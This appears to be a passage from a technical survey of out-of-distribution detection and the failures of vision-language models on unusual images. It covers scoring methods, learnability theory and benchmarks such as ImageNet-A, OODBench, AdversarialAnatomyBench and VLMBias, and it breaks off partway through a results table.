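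An aeroplane compared only with "cat" and "dog" has to match one of them at least as well as the other. Some methods therefore add "negative" names for things outside the user's list. A method called NegLabel takes words from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the class names. Other methods ask a language model to suggest names. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, use this score for K class names and L negative names:

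S(x) = max_{i ≤ K} p_i − β × max_{K < k ≤ K+L} p_k

The probabilities p come from a softmax over all K + L names, and β is 0.25. In an exaggerated example, a photograph of an aeroplane might get 0.05 for "cat", 0.05 for "dog" and 0.90 for the negative name "aeroplane", so its score is 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.90, or about −0.18. A photograph of a cat that gets 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for each other name scores about 0.89.

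Xu and colleagues get their negative names from LLaVA, an open VLM. To find names for things that resemble the known classes, they give LLaVA each class's name and a typical picture of it. This worked poorly for very different things, because the suggestions stayed too close to the picture. For those, they first ask for a name in text, have an image generator draw it, and then give LLaVA the drawing to get a final name.

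Negation is another way to describe what an image is not. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write phrases such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur" to sharpen the boundary between wolves and tigers. They acknowledge that CLIP's text encoder may miss the "no", a weakness that Kamath and colleagues also measured, so they train additional layers to compensate.

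Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, apply the energy formula to CLIP's similarities. In the simplest version, they compute the energy E₀, replace the highest similarity with zero, compute the energy again as E₁, and use the difference as the score:

ΔEnergy(x) = E₁(x) − E₀(x)

A familiar image should match one name strongly, so removing that match should change its energy more than it would for an unfamiliar image. Zhu and colleagues prove that familiar images get the higher score, but they assume that a familiar image matches its best name more closely than an unfamiliar image matches its own. If that were always true, the highest similarity alone would separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The theorem is therefore of little use for images that closely match the wrong name.

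### AUROC and the rarity of unfamiliar images

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random in-distribution image, with ties counting as half. Suppose two OOD images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three in-distribution images score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

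Calculating AUROC requires no threshold, but a detector in use needs one. Many papers therefore also report FPR95, the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. A method can improve one measure much more than the other. Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, the small set of animals and vehicles, against six other image collections. Using energy instead of the softmax score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC fell on two of the collections, textures and house numbers. Energy can still help distinguish images whose softmax scores are nearly equal. One house-number photograph had a top probability of 0.99, almost the same as the 1.0 for a familiar image, but its energy was −7.1, compared with −11.2 for the familiar image.

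AUROC also does not depend on how rare unfamiliar images are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are right. If half of the images were OOD, 95% of the alarms would be right with the same detector and the same AUROC. To make half of the alarms right at the 1% rate, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%.

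*A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning* (Shalev, Shalev and Keshet, 2022) adds a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, because AUROC is less suitable when one kind of image greatly outnumbers the other. But precision depends on the mix of images in the test, so a test in which half the images are out-of-distribution gives a misleading figure for a tool that rarely receives such images. There is no agreed figure for how rare out-of-distribution images are in open-ended description.

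### When detection can be learned

The theory of machine learning offers some limits on what any detector can achieve. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), study algorithms that get familiar images with their labels but no unfamiliar ones. They measure the error, or risk, of a detector h as

R^α(h) = (1 − α) × R^in(h) + α × R^out(h)

where R^in is the risk on familiar images, R^out is the risk on unfamiliar ones, and α is the unfamiliar share. Detection is "learnable" if some algorithm gets as close as one likes to the lowest achievable risk as its training set grows. It must do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

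If any pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case of detectors that always give the same answer. The difficulty comes from overlap. Suppose the same blurred photograph could come from either distribution. The best response then depends on how often each distribution produces it and on α, and training images from the familiar distribution reveal neither the unfamiliar distribution nor α. Fang and colleagues express the requirement as a condition on the lowest achievable risks:

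min R^α = (1 − α) × min R^in + α × min R^out

One detector must be able to do as well on both kinds of image together as separate detectors could do on each. If a detector could be perfect on either kind alone, any overlap between the two kinds breaks this condition.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be unlearnable when overlap is ruled out, given three further assumptions. First, for every image, the algorithm has an available detector that would flag it as unfamiliar. Second, the set of detectors has limited complexity, in a technical sense that normally makes ordinary classification learnable. Third, there is no upper limit on how many different images a detector can accept as familiar. Roughly, any finite training set leaves gaps between its images, and an unfamiliar distribution could occupy any of them.

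The positive results need stronger assumptions. When the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, a large enough neural network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs of a fixed size form a finite set, but a colour picture of only 100 × 100 pixels has 256^30,000 possible versions, so this guarantee is of little practical use. When there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if one detector can be nearly optimal for a familiar distribution and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.

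A gap between familiar and unfamiliar images helps much more. If every unfamiliar image lies more than some fixed distance from every familiar one, detection is learnable with suitable detectors and a bounded range of inputs. This is a mathematical version of far OOD, such as house numbers given to a network trained on animals. In near OOD, familiar and unfamiliar images may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of near OOD open. In their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on α. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

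Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach somewhat more optimistic conclusions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Under their relaxed definition, the algorithm must still succeed, but nobody has to know in advance how many training images it will need. A lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images is still not enough, which disproves one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. A fixed gap between them is enough, and so is a lack of overlap if the distribution of either familiar or unfamiliar images is smooth enough.

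The method considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the training images, and accepts a new image only if it would not count as unfamiliar under any of them. If the gap is known to be τ, the method accepts any image within a distance τ of a training image. The guarantee depends on knowing τ and having a distance measure that reflects the relevant differences. A five-legged dog is close to ordinary dogs by most measures, so this kind of detector would probably accept it.

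### The case that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the models that detectors rely on. They argue that a network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn the features that distinguish a dog from either, even though the difference is easy to learn. Similarly, the cat–dog classifier that mistakes an aeroplane for a cat was not trained to tell aeroplanes from cats. The aeroplane's features may also lie close to the average cat's, so a distance score can miss it too, and no formula applied afterwards can recover a difference that the features do not record.

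By this argument, softmax and energy scores mostly measure whether the model is uncertain between its labels, and distance scores measure whether the image's features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which reached 95% accuracy on them. When they tested it on dog images, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

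To find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues built an "oracle". They extracted features from ImageNet images and three out-of-distribution (OOD) collections, using four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 labels. They then trained a linear classifier on examples of both kinds and tested it on new ones. This gives the oracle an advantage over ordinary detectors, which don't train on examples from the OOD collections, yet it still could not separate the harder collections cleanly from ImageNet. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can miss patterns that a more flexible one would find.

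The features also contain much information that is irrelevant to detection. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the features varied, and kept only the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two transformer networks, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions required the OOD images. The choice that worked best for one OOD collection worsened detection of the other two, so a developer can't make it without knowing which kinds of OOD images the system will encounter.

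Scores based on logits misclassified both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several labelled objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so the model's uncertainty about the label is justified even though the photographs come from its training distribution. The scores separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about a set of striped textures as about familiar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax, energy and similar scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 networks.

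### Attempted cures

Larger models and datasets help, but Li and colleagues find that performance on near OOD improves very slowly. The largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on web images, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on their hardest comparison. Even the best detection score fell short of the oracle at every size.

Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier on additional images that belong to none of its classes and rewards it for being uncertain about them:

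loss = (average loss on familiar images) + α × (average loss on outliers, with all K labels equally correct)

The weight α sets how much the outliers count. In Li and colleagues' test with a CIFAR-10 classifier, training with outliers improved detection of most new kinds of object. It did not help with handwritten digits, which looked very different from the training outliers. The classifier also became less accurate on familiar images, and its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by more than 10%. A description tool with this flaw would be worse at recognising a kitchen in a badly lit photograph, the kind of picture for which a blind user most needs a correct answer.

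Adding a label for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

Other methods estimate uncertainty in the model's parameters, for example by training several networks and checking whether their predictions differ. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, it would disappear, even though the model could still encounter unfamiliar images, such as pictures of aeroplanes.

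Another method is to model the images themselves and estimate p(x), how likely each image is. However, p(x) alone does not determine the probability that an image is OOD, which by Bayes' rule depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x). Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data, centred on 0, assigns the same likelihood to −2 and +2, although +2 is much more often unfamiliar. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data very badly but reaches an AUROC of about 0.92, because it assigns lower likelihoods to higher values.

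### Failure detection and newer evidence

One reply to Li and colleagues is that detecting unfamiliar images is the wrong target, because the user of a classifier mainly needs to know when its answer is wrong. On this view, detectors should measure uncertainty between labels. A photograph of a desk that could equally be labeled "keyboard" or "mouse" deserves a warning, even though it is familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper aimed to detect both mistakes and OOD images.

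Current tests sometimes penalise a detector for flagging a classifier's mistakes. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard ImageNet classifier correctly labelled only 54% of a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures of known classes. The test counts all of these pictures as in-distribution, so a detector loses points for flagging one that the classifier got wrong, even though the warning would be useful to someone who relies on the label.

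Confidence-based scores can still fail for the cat–dog classifier when the goal is failure detection, meaning detecting wrong answers instead of OOD images. If the classifier labels an aeroplane "cat" with high confidence, the score misses both the OOD image and the wrong answer. Li and colleagues' argument about missing features therefore applies to failure detection too, but their complaint about ambiguous familiar images is much weaker there.

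A stronger reply is that newer models no longer learn from a short list of labels. CLIP learned from captions that mention cats, dogs and aeroplanes, so its training favours features that separate them. Results on very different (far OOD) images support this. With the largest CLIP model on which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared methods, MCM separated ImageNet classes from far OOD images with an AUROC of 0.91, and NegLabel reached 0.95. On near OOD images, the figures were only 0.73 and 0.78.

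How well negative names work also depends on how well CLIP recognizes the subject. On a set of texture photographs, none of the earlier CLIP-based methods got an AUROC above 0.70 for near OOD, and NegLabel often did worse than MCM, which uses no negative names. With one of the smaller CLIP models, NegLabel's AUROC was 0.52.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' own method averages the label probabilities of three classifiers: an ordinary one trained on the classes, CLIP with class names, and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features. The OOD score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities,

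H = −[p₁ × log p₁ + … + p_K × log p_K]

which is high when the probabilities are spread over many labels. With the large CLIP model, this reached 0.82 on near OOD and 0.95 on far OOD for ImageNet, and 0.81 and 0.99 for textures. But SCALE, a method that uses only an ordinary ImageNet classifier, did about as well on ImageNet, with 0.81 and 0.97. Another, CombOOD, has a reported near-OOD figure of 0.95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left it out of their tests on other datasets because of problems with its implementation, so it is hard to know how widely that result applies.

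Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that detectors also discard useful information by using only a network's final layer. They computed MCM at several layers of CLIP and averaged the results, using no OOD images to choose the layers. For one version of CLIP on ImageNet, the average FPR95 fell from 42% to 31%, although it rose from 37% to 46% on one of the four OOD collections. This weakens the idea that the oracle's error is irreducible, because the oracle used only the features just before the output. The benefit depends heavily on the model. Ordinary supervised transformers gained little, and two newer image–text models did not match CLIP's gains.

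The 2026 results are impressive mainly on easy comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested their LLaVA method on birds, cars, food and pets, with scenes, textures, plants and similar pictures as the OOD images. Its best average FPR95 was 1.4%, but using only CLIP's highest similarity, without negative names, gave 1.6% and did better on pets. He and colleagues report AUROC gains of 1 to 4 percentage points over the best earlier method when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set. The gain was smallest on CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles most resemble the familiar classes. Zhu and colleagues report larger gains, of 10% to 25%, on difficult ImageNet comparisons.

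*Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) argues that the main weakness of such detectors is poorly calibrated image–text similarity, which becomes unreliable when the images change, rather than a lack of knowledge about OOD images. This would explain why adding more negative names helps so little on textures. It also suggests that the wider range of features learned by image–text models partly answers Li and colleagues' objection, but that the scores computed from those features are still unreliable on near OOD.

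### Detection for systems that write sentences

All of these scores need a list of labels or class names, which a description doesn't have. In 2022, Shalev and colleagues proposed an early substitute, the logarithm of the probability that a captioning model gives to its whole caption. The detector rejected an image if this value was low. They trained six captioning models on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with captions, and tested them on eight kinds of OOD images. The overall AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.90, compared with 0.73 and 0.76 for two detectors based on an image classifier.

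The average combines very different results for different kinds of image. In the four models with separate results, random noise and cartoon faces were easy to detect, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99. Natural photographs of objects missing from the training captions were harder, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.77. Shalev and colleagues collected 4,067 of these photographs, covering 38 kinds of object, and they are much closer to what a person might photograph than random noise is.

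Nouns, verbs and adjectives were useful for detection because they had lower probabilities on unfamiliar images. Words such as "the" and "in" had about the same probability on familiar and unfamiliar images. Detection also depended on how a model chose its words. One model had an AUROC of 0.74 on unfamiliar objects when it searched for a highly probable caption, but only 0.56 when it picked each word at random from the ten most likely. Random choice lowers the probability of captions for familiar images too, which makes them harder to distinguish from captions for unfamiliar ones.

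This score is hard to apply to the long descriptions that VLMs write. If every word has a probability of 0.8, a ten-word caption has a probability of about 11%, and a twenty-word caption about 1%, however familiar the image is. Averaging over the words removes the effect of length, but many high-probability words can then hide one low-probability noun. A model may also split its probability between "couch" and "sofa", which lowers the probability of each even when the object is not in doubt.

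A more serious problem is that expectation could make a false description look safe. The words "a giraffe with brown" already make "spots" likely, even when the image shows the spotless calf. *Residual Decoding* isolates the image's contribution using the ratio of a word's probability with the image to its probability without it, but a low ratio cannot by itself distinguish a correct expectation from a false one. The image of an ordinary giraffe also adds little to the probability of "spots", because the word was already likely.

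More recent multimodal methods may still need a list of labels. In Xu and colleagues' method, a VLM proposes the negative names, but CLIP still does the scoring and the result is a decision about named classes. Lin and colleagues describe research that counts an image as OOD if the model gets it wrong. This approach is easier to adapt to sentences. A person can mark each claim in a description as right or wrong, and a detector can learn to predict those marks without deciding whether the whole image is familiar. For the calf, it could then accept "giraffe" and flag "spots". A VLM can also decline in words, without a separate score, and researchers have tested this on photographs taken by blind people.

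## Test sets of unusual photographs

To measure how often models err on unusual photographs, researchers need a collection of such photographs with known correct answers. They can ask people to photograph objects in odd positions, search for rare scenes, or run a model on a large pool of photographs and keep the ones it gets wrong. The last method guarantees a low score for that model and makes low scores likely for similar models.

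### Three early test sets

The best-known test sets date from around 2019 and were built for classifiers trained on ImageNet. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which imitates photographs taken under unusual conditions. A program adds 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and weather effects, to ordinary ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

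An earlier paper on the set, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), gives two ways to score a network. One adds up its error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The other does the same after subtracting each network's error rate on undamaged pictures. In an invented example, AlexNet is wrong on 40% of clean pictures and 80% of damaged ones, and a newer network is wrong on 25% and 65%. The newer network's plain score is 65/80, or 0.81, an apparent improvement on AlexNet's score of 1. Its relative score is (65 − 25)/(80 − 40), or 1, because damage raises both networks' error rates by 40 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that real ResNets were far more accurate than AlexNet, but their relative robustness had barely changed.

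Crowd workers took new photographs for ObjectNet, while its designers controlled the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the photographs show movable indoor objects that many people own, and 18,574 of the photographs show one of the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet also covers. Classifiers were about 40–45% less accurate on these than on ImageNet. Nobody picked the photographs because a model had failed on them, so selection does not explain the drop.

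Clutter might explain some of the errors. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the original test showed classifiers scenes containing several objects but accepted only one as the right answer. If that answer was a chair, a classifier that named the table next to it would be marked wrong. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) recommends labelling every object in the picture and accepting any of them as correct.

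*Objaverse* (2022) avoids clutter by using computer-generated pictures of 3D objects on plain backgrounds, with each object shown from 12 random angles. Versions of CLIP recognised an object from at least one of the 12 angles much more often than from a single random angle. This comparison exaggerates the effect of angle, because 12 attempts give a model more chances to succeed than one. A model with an independent 50% chance on each picture would succeed at least once 99.98% of the time. Still, only the angle changes between pictures of the same object, so CLIP's answers clearly depend on it.

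### Photographs chosen because a model failed

ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), consists of unedited photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, misclassified. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet labels from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same mistake could appear, then picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The classifier test left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the final set has 80.

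DenseNet-121, a network that was not used in the filtering, labelled only about 2% of the 7,500 photographs correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal photographs of the same 200 categories. Many errors seemed to come from the shortcuts that theory predicts. Classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. They labelled different frames of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

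Collecting any model's mistakes will make that model look bad, so a test set built this way is more informative if other models make the same mistakes. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of photographs, and a researcher keeps only the ones that the first gets wrong. The second will get 90% of these right if its errors are unrelated to the first's, and none right if it makes exactly the same errors. DenseNet-121's accuracy of 2% therefore shows that it shares nearly all of these failures with ResNet-50, possibly because the two networks have similar designs and learned from the same photographs.

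The 2% figure does not measure how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because the filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs and the final selection does not show how common such pictures are. The comparison with people is also not quite fair. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, but students had already removed the unclear pictures by hand.

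### Better generalisation or familiar pictures

CLIP and other models trained on captioned web images later did much better on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They may have learned features that work on unusual pictures, or their training data may have contained similar pictures. ImageNet-A's photographs come from public websites, so a training set collected from the web could easily include some of them.

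A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which ResNet-50 nevertheless labelled with high confidence. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus*, for which the classifier has no label, although it has one for triceratops. DenseNet-121 performed near chance at telling these pictures apart from familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K, the larger collection that the pictures came from. On ImageNet-A, training with ten times as many images of the usual kind raised accuracy by less than 10%. Both results suggest that the content of the training data matters more than the amount, but neither shows which explanation is right for CLIP.

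### OODBench and objects that captions leave out

OODBench treats an object as unfamiliar if a model's training links it only weakly to its name. Lin and colleagues took everyday photographs from COCO and LVIS and street scenes from two driving datasets, nuScenes and Cityscapes. They paired each photograph with a kind of object in it and used CLIP and BLIP-2, another image–text model, to score how well the photograph matched that kind of object. A model flagged a pair if the score was below 0.05 or if another kind of object matched the photograph better. The "hard" part of the test has about 18,000 pairs that both models flagged, and the "simple" part has about 22,000 that only one flagged.

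Taken literally, this rule flags every object in a photograph except the best match. In an ordinary picture of a man, a dog and a frisbee, at least two of the three would count as out-of-distribution. OODBench therefore mostly tests whether models notice secondary or odd-looking objects. That matters for description tools, but it is a different skill from recognising an unusual animal such as a spotless giraffe.

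For each pair, a VLM answers separately whether the image contains the object and whether it does not. Guessing scores 50%. The table gives the accuracy of five of the ten models that Lin and colleagues tested.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
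| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025 (the Gemini model is apparently version 1.5), and current models are much stronger. Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard pairs than on the simple ones, so agreement between CLIP and BLIP-2 does not always predict which pairs are harder for another model. Many of the errors were omissions. When the correct answer was "yes", GPT-4o gave it for 96% of ordinary pairs but only 71% of hard ones.

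In a follow-up test, having to count objects lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than unusualness did. The model correctly judged whether an object was present in 95% of ordinary cases and 76% of hard ones. When it also had to count the objects, it was right in 48% of ordinary cases and 36% of hard ones. Asking models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on hard pairs from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 92.0% to 78.1%.

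The objection about selecting failures applies here too, because a low score from CLIP or BLIP-2 is close to a failure. It applies especially directly to LLaVA-NeXT, which uses a version of CLIP as its image encoder. Lin and colleagues answer the objection in several ways.

Lin and colleagues replaced the filter models with two others, GroupViT and LiT, and rebuilt the part of the test that uses COCO. The accuracy of the four VLMs they checked changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. This rules out a quirk of CLIP or BLIP-2 as the cause of the results, but all four filter models score how well images match text, so they may share the same blind spots. The number of filter models mattered more. VLMs scored highest with one filter model, much lower with two, and somewhat higher than that with three or four. The researchers chose two because they took the lowest scores as a sign that the pairs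 were closest to what is truly out-of-distribution for VLMs, so the low scores are partly a result of that choice.

They also compared OODBench with ordinary "hard samples", which contain objects that a separate object detector was unsure about. Only 206 of OODBench's 5,079 hard pairs from COCO, about 4%, were among these samples. Gemini lost 6 percentage points on the hard samples and 25 on OODBench's hard pairs, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 33 and 15. OODBench is therefore not just a set of images that are difficult for any vision system. But the comparison can't show that its pairs are unfamiliar, since two filters can select different photographs for many reasons.

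The most direct evidence comes from training data. Lin and colleagues found 50 open models trained on COCO with enough published detail to check. They applied their filter to COCO's training photographs, then searched the captions, questions and other text that came with each photograph for the flagged object. They could be 95% confident that the text mentioned the object in at most 5% of cases for 49 models, but in at most 2% of cases for only 27.

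This supports the claim that training text rarely names such objects in the photographs where they appear. The models may still have learned to recognise these objects, because a frisbee left out of one caption may be the subject of thousands of others. Only two of the ten VLMs tested on OODBench, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, were among the 50 models. Many of the 50 belong to the same families and share training data, so their results are not all independent.

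### ViSiP-Bench and scenes that contradict common sense

For ViSiP-Bench, Ma and colleagues chose pictures that contradict common expectations, whether or not a model had failed on them. Claude Opus 4.7 listed 1,200 such expectations in six areas, including physical properties, customs and science, and proposed three rare but possible exceptions to each. Ma and colleagues then searched the web for photographs of the exceptions. When they could not find enough, they generated images, some in the style of anime or an oil painting. The scores are therefore only partly evidence about photographs, and Ma and colleagues do not report what share of the images were generated.

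The finished set has 4,500 pictures, each with a question and four possible answers. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy had written, most leading models answered 114.

Ma and colleagues first have each model answer the questions without the pictures, then exclude any it gets right. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the rest, with 69.9% accuracy, followed by Gemini 3 Flash (in a preview version) at 68.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 65.9%. The best open model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached 63.0%, and the weakest, which has half a billion parameters, reached 21.5%. These models are much more recent than those tested on OODBench, although newer ones have since replaced them at the frontier.

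Excluding questions that a model answers correctly without the picture has little effect on its score, although the model would also have answered some of them correctly with the picture. GPT-5.5 had 39 questions excluded, and counting them all as correct would raise its accuracy only to 70.2%. Random guessing would get about 1,125 of the 4,500 questions right, so GPT-5.5's 39 correct answers without the pictures also confirm that the questions work as intended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the fewest right without the pictures, 22, perhaps because a related model had written the list of expectations.

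GPT-5.5 repeated its blind answer for 35% of the questions testing expectations about science and mathematics, but only 12% of those about physical properties. A wrong sum may be a special case, because a model that answers 114 might be correcting the boy's arithmetic instead of misreading it.

ViSiP-Bench has no matching set of ordinary pictures and no human scores, so an accuracy of 70% could mean that unusual scenes lowered GPT-5.5's score by almost 30 percentage points, or that some questions would be difficult with any picture. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) also collected real photographs of odd scenes for *Multimodal UNcommonsense*, but they score how well a model explains a scene, not whether it recognises what is there.

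### Rare anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) presents AdversarialAnatomyBench, a medical test set that pairs 100 images of rare anatomy with 100 of typical anatomy. Most are scans and X-rays, and some are photographs. The researchers chose the rare images because the anatomy was rare, not because a model had failed on them. Both images in a pair come with the same simple question, such as how many fingers or kidneys are visible.

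Across 25 VLMs, accuracy averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5 scored 80% on the typical images and 44% on the rare ones, the highest rare-image accuracy of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81% and 40%. Three medical students with little experience of radiology averaged 91% and 83%, so the rare images were somewhat harder for them too, but the gap was 8 percentage points, compared with about 40 for the models.

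The models' wrong answers usually matched typical anatomy. For hands or feet with extra digits, models answered "five" 74% of the time. For two kidneys fused into one, they answered "two" 96% of the time. The gap persisted when Mayer and colleagues blurred and degraded all of the images equally, so poor image quality does not explain it. All of the images are public, so some may have been in the models' training data, but that should have made the rare ones easier.

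Mayer and colleagues then reversed the expectation. In a new prompt, they told the models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave the answer this would imply, and instructed them to answer differently only with direct visual evidence. The suggested answer was correct for rare images, but for typical images it was an incorrect answer taken from a rare case. GPT-5's accuracy on rare anatomy rose from 44% to 95%, while its accuracy on typical anatomy fell from 80% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed almost as much, and Llama 4 Maverick's changed much less.

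GPT-5 accepted the suggestion for 95% of the rare images and at most 58% of the typical ones. A model that ignored the images would have accepted it equally often for both kinds, so GPT-5 was using them. This fits the Bayesian account better than the idea that GPT-5 extracts nothing relevant from the images. The 95% does not mean that GPT-5 had learned to see rare anatomy, because it could get that score by repeating the prompt.

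Other results suggest that models often extract weak evidence from images. When Mayer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around each finger, kidney or other structure, it drew the correct number of boxes for 84% of typical images and 10% of rare ones. They think this suggests that the errors arise before the model puts its answer into words. However, the language model that writes the answer also writes the coordinates of the boxes, so its bias toward typical images could affect both.

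Asking models whether anything in an image was atypical was not much use either, since most said yes for most images, with rare and typical anatomy alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained its answers best, but it named the relevant feature in only 34% of the rare images it called atypical. When models could answer "Unsure", they did so for about 3% of images, and no more often for rare anatomy than for typical.

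The effect of model size differs between the tests. On ViSiP-Bench, accuracy in the Qwen3-VL family rose from 34% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On rare anatomy, the same two models scored 25% and 27%, and a 235-billion-parameter version scored 26%. One possible reason is that larger models learn a lot from web data about rare everyday scenes but little about how to read scans.

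The scores are imprecise because there are only 100 rare images. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 is 38–50%. Its accuracy also varied widely between questions, and it got every rare image wrong for 16 of the 34. The wording of the question can also reverse the result. Mayer and colleagues wrote questions about medical decisions for 70 of the images, such as whether one resuscitation team was enough for a delivery when the scan showed twins or triplets. GPT-5 chose correctly for 89% of the rare cases and only 23% of the typical ones. It tended to pick the more cautious option, which was correct only for the rare anatomy.

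## Experiments with edited images

Photographs of rare things usually differ from photographs of common things in other ways too. Even the paired scans in AdversarialAnatomyBench show different patients, so the rare one may be harder to read for an unrelated reason. Editing avoids most of this problem. A researcher takes a picture of a familiar subject, changes one fact about it, such as giving a dog a fifth leg, and asks a model the same question about both versions. Researchers call the edited version a counterfactual image. If the model is right about the original dog and wrong about the edited one, either the extra leg or some trace of the editing caused the mistake.

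A correct answer about the original picture shows that the model knows the subject, but not that it used the picture. Suppose a model reads and uses the number of legs in a share q of pictures, and gives the usual number for the rest. It will be right about every original and about a share q of the edited pictures. The drop in accuracy, 1 − q, measures how often the usual answer replaces the visible one. The drop alone cannot show whether the model failed to extract the number or extracted it but didn't use it, so researchers have had to add other tests.

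### How often models give the usual answer

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents VLMBias, a test built from altered images of seven kinds of subject. An image generator added a third leg to 23 kinds of bird and a fifth leg to 68 kinds of mammal, and people kept only the pictures that clearly showed the extra leg. Other edits gave Adidas shoes a fourth stripe, added a star to a flag, removed a piece from a chess starting position, or added a row to a Sudoku grid. Vo and colleagues also changed optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong. The last subject was a new kind of grid, in which the number of dots or tally marks follows a pattern that one cell breaks. Models could not have learned these grids from the web, so the expectation comes from the rest of the picture.

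The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from early 2025. All of them scored 100% on control questions about unaltered subjects, which covered everything except the new grids. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05% for neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

| Subject | Correct answer | Expected but wrong answer |
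|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
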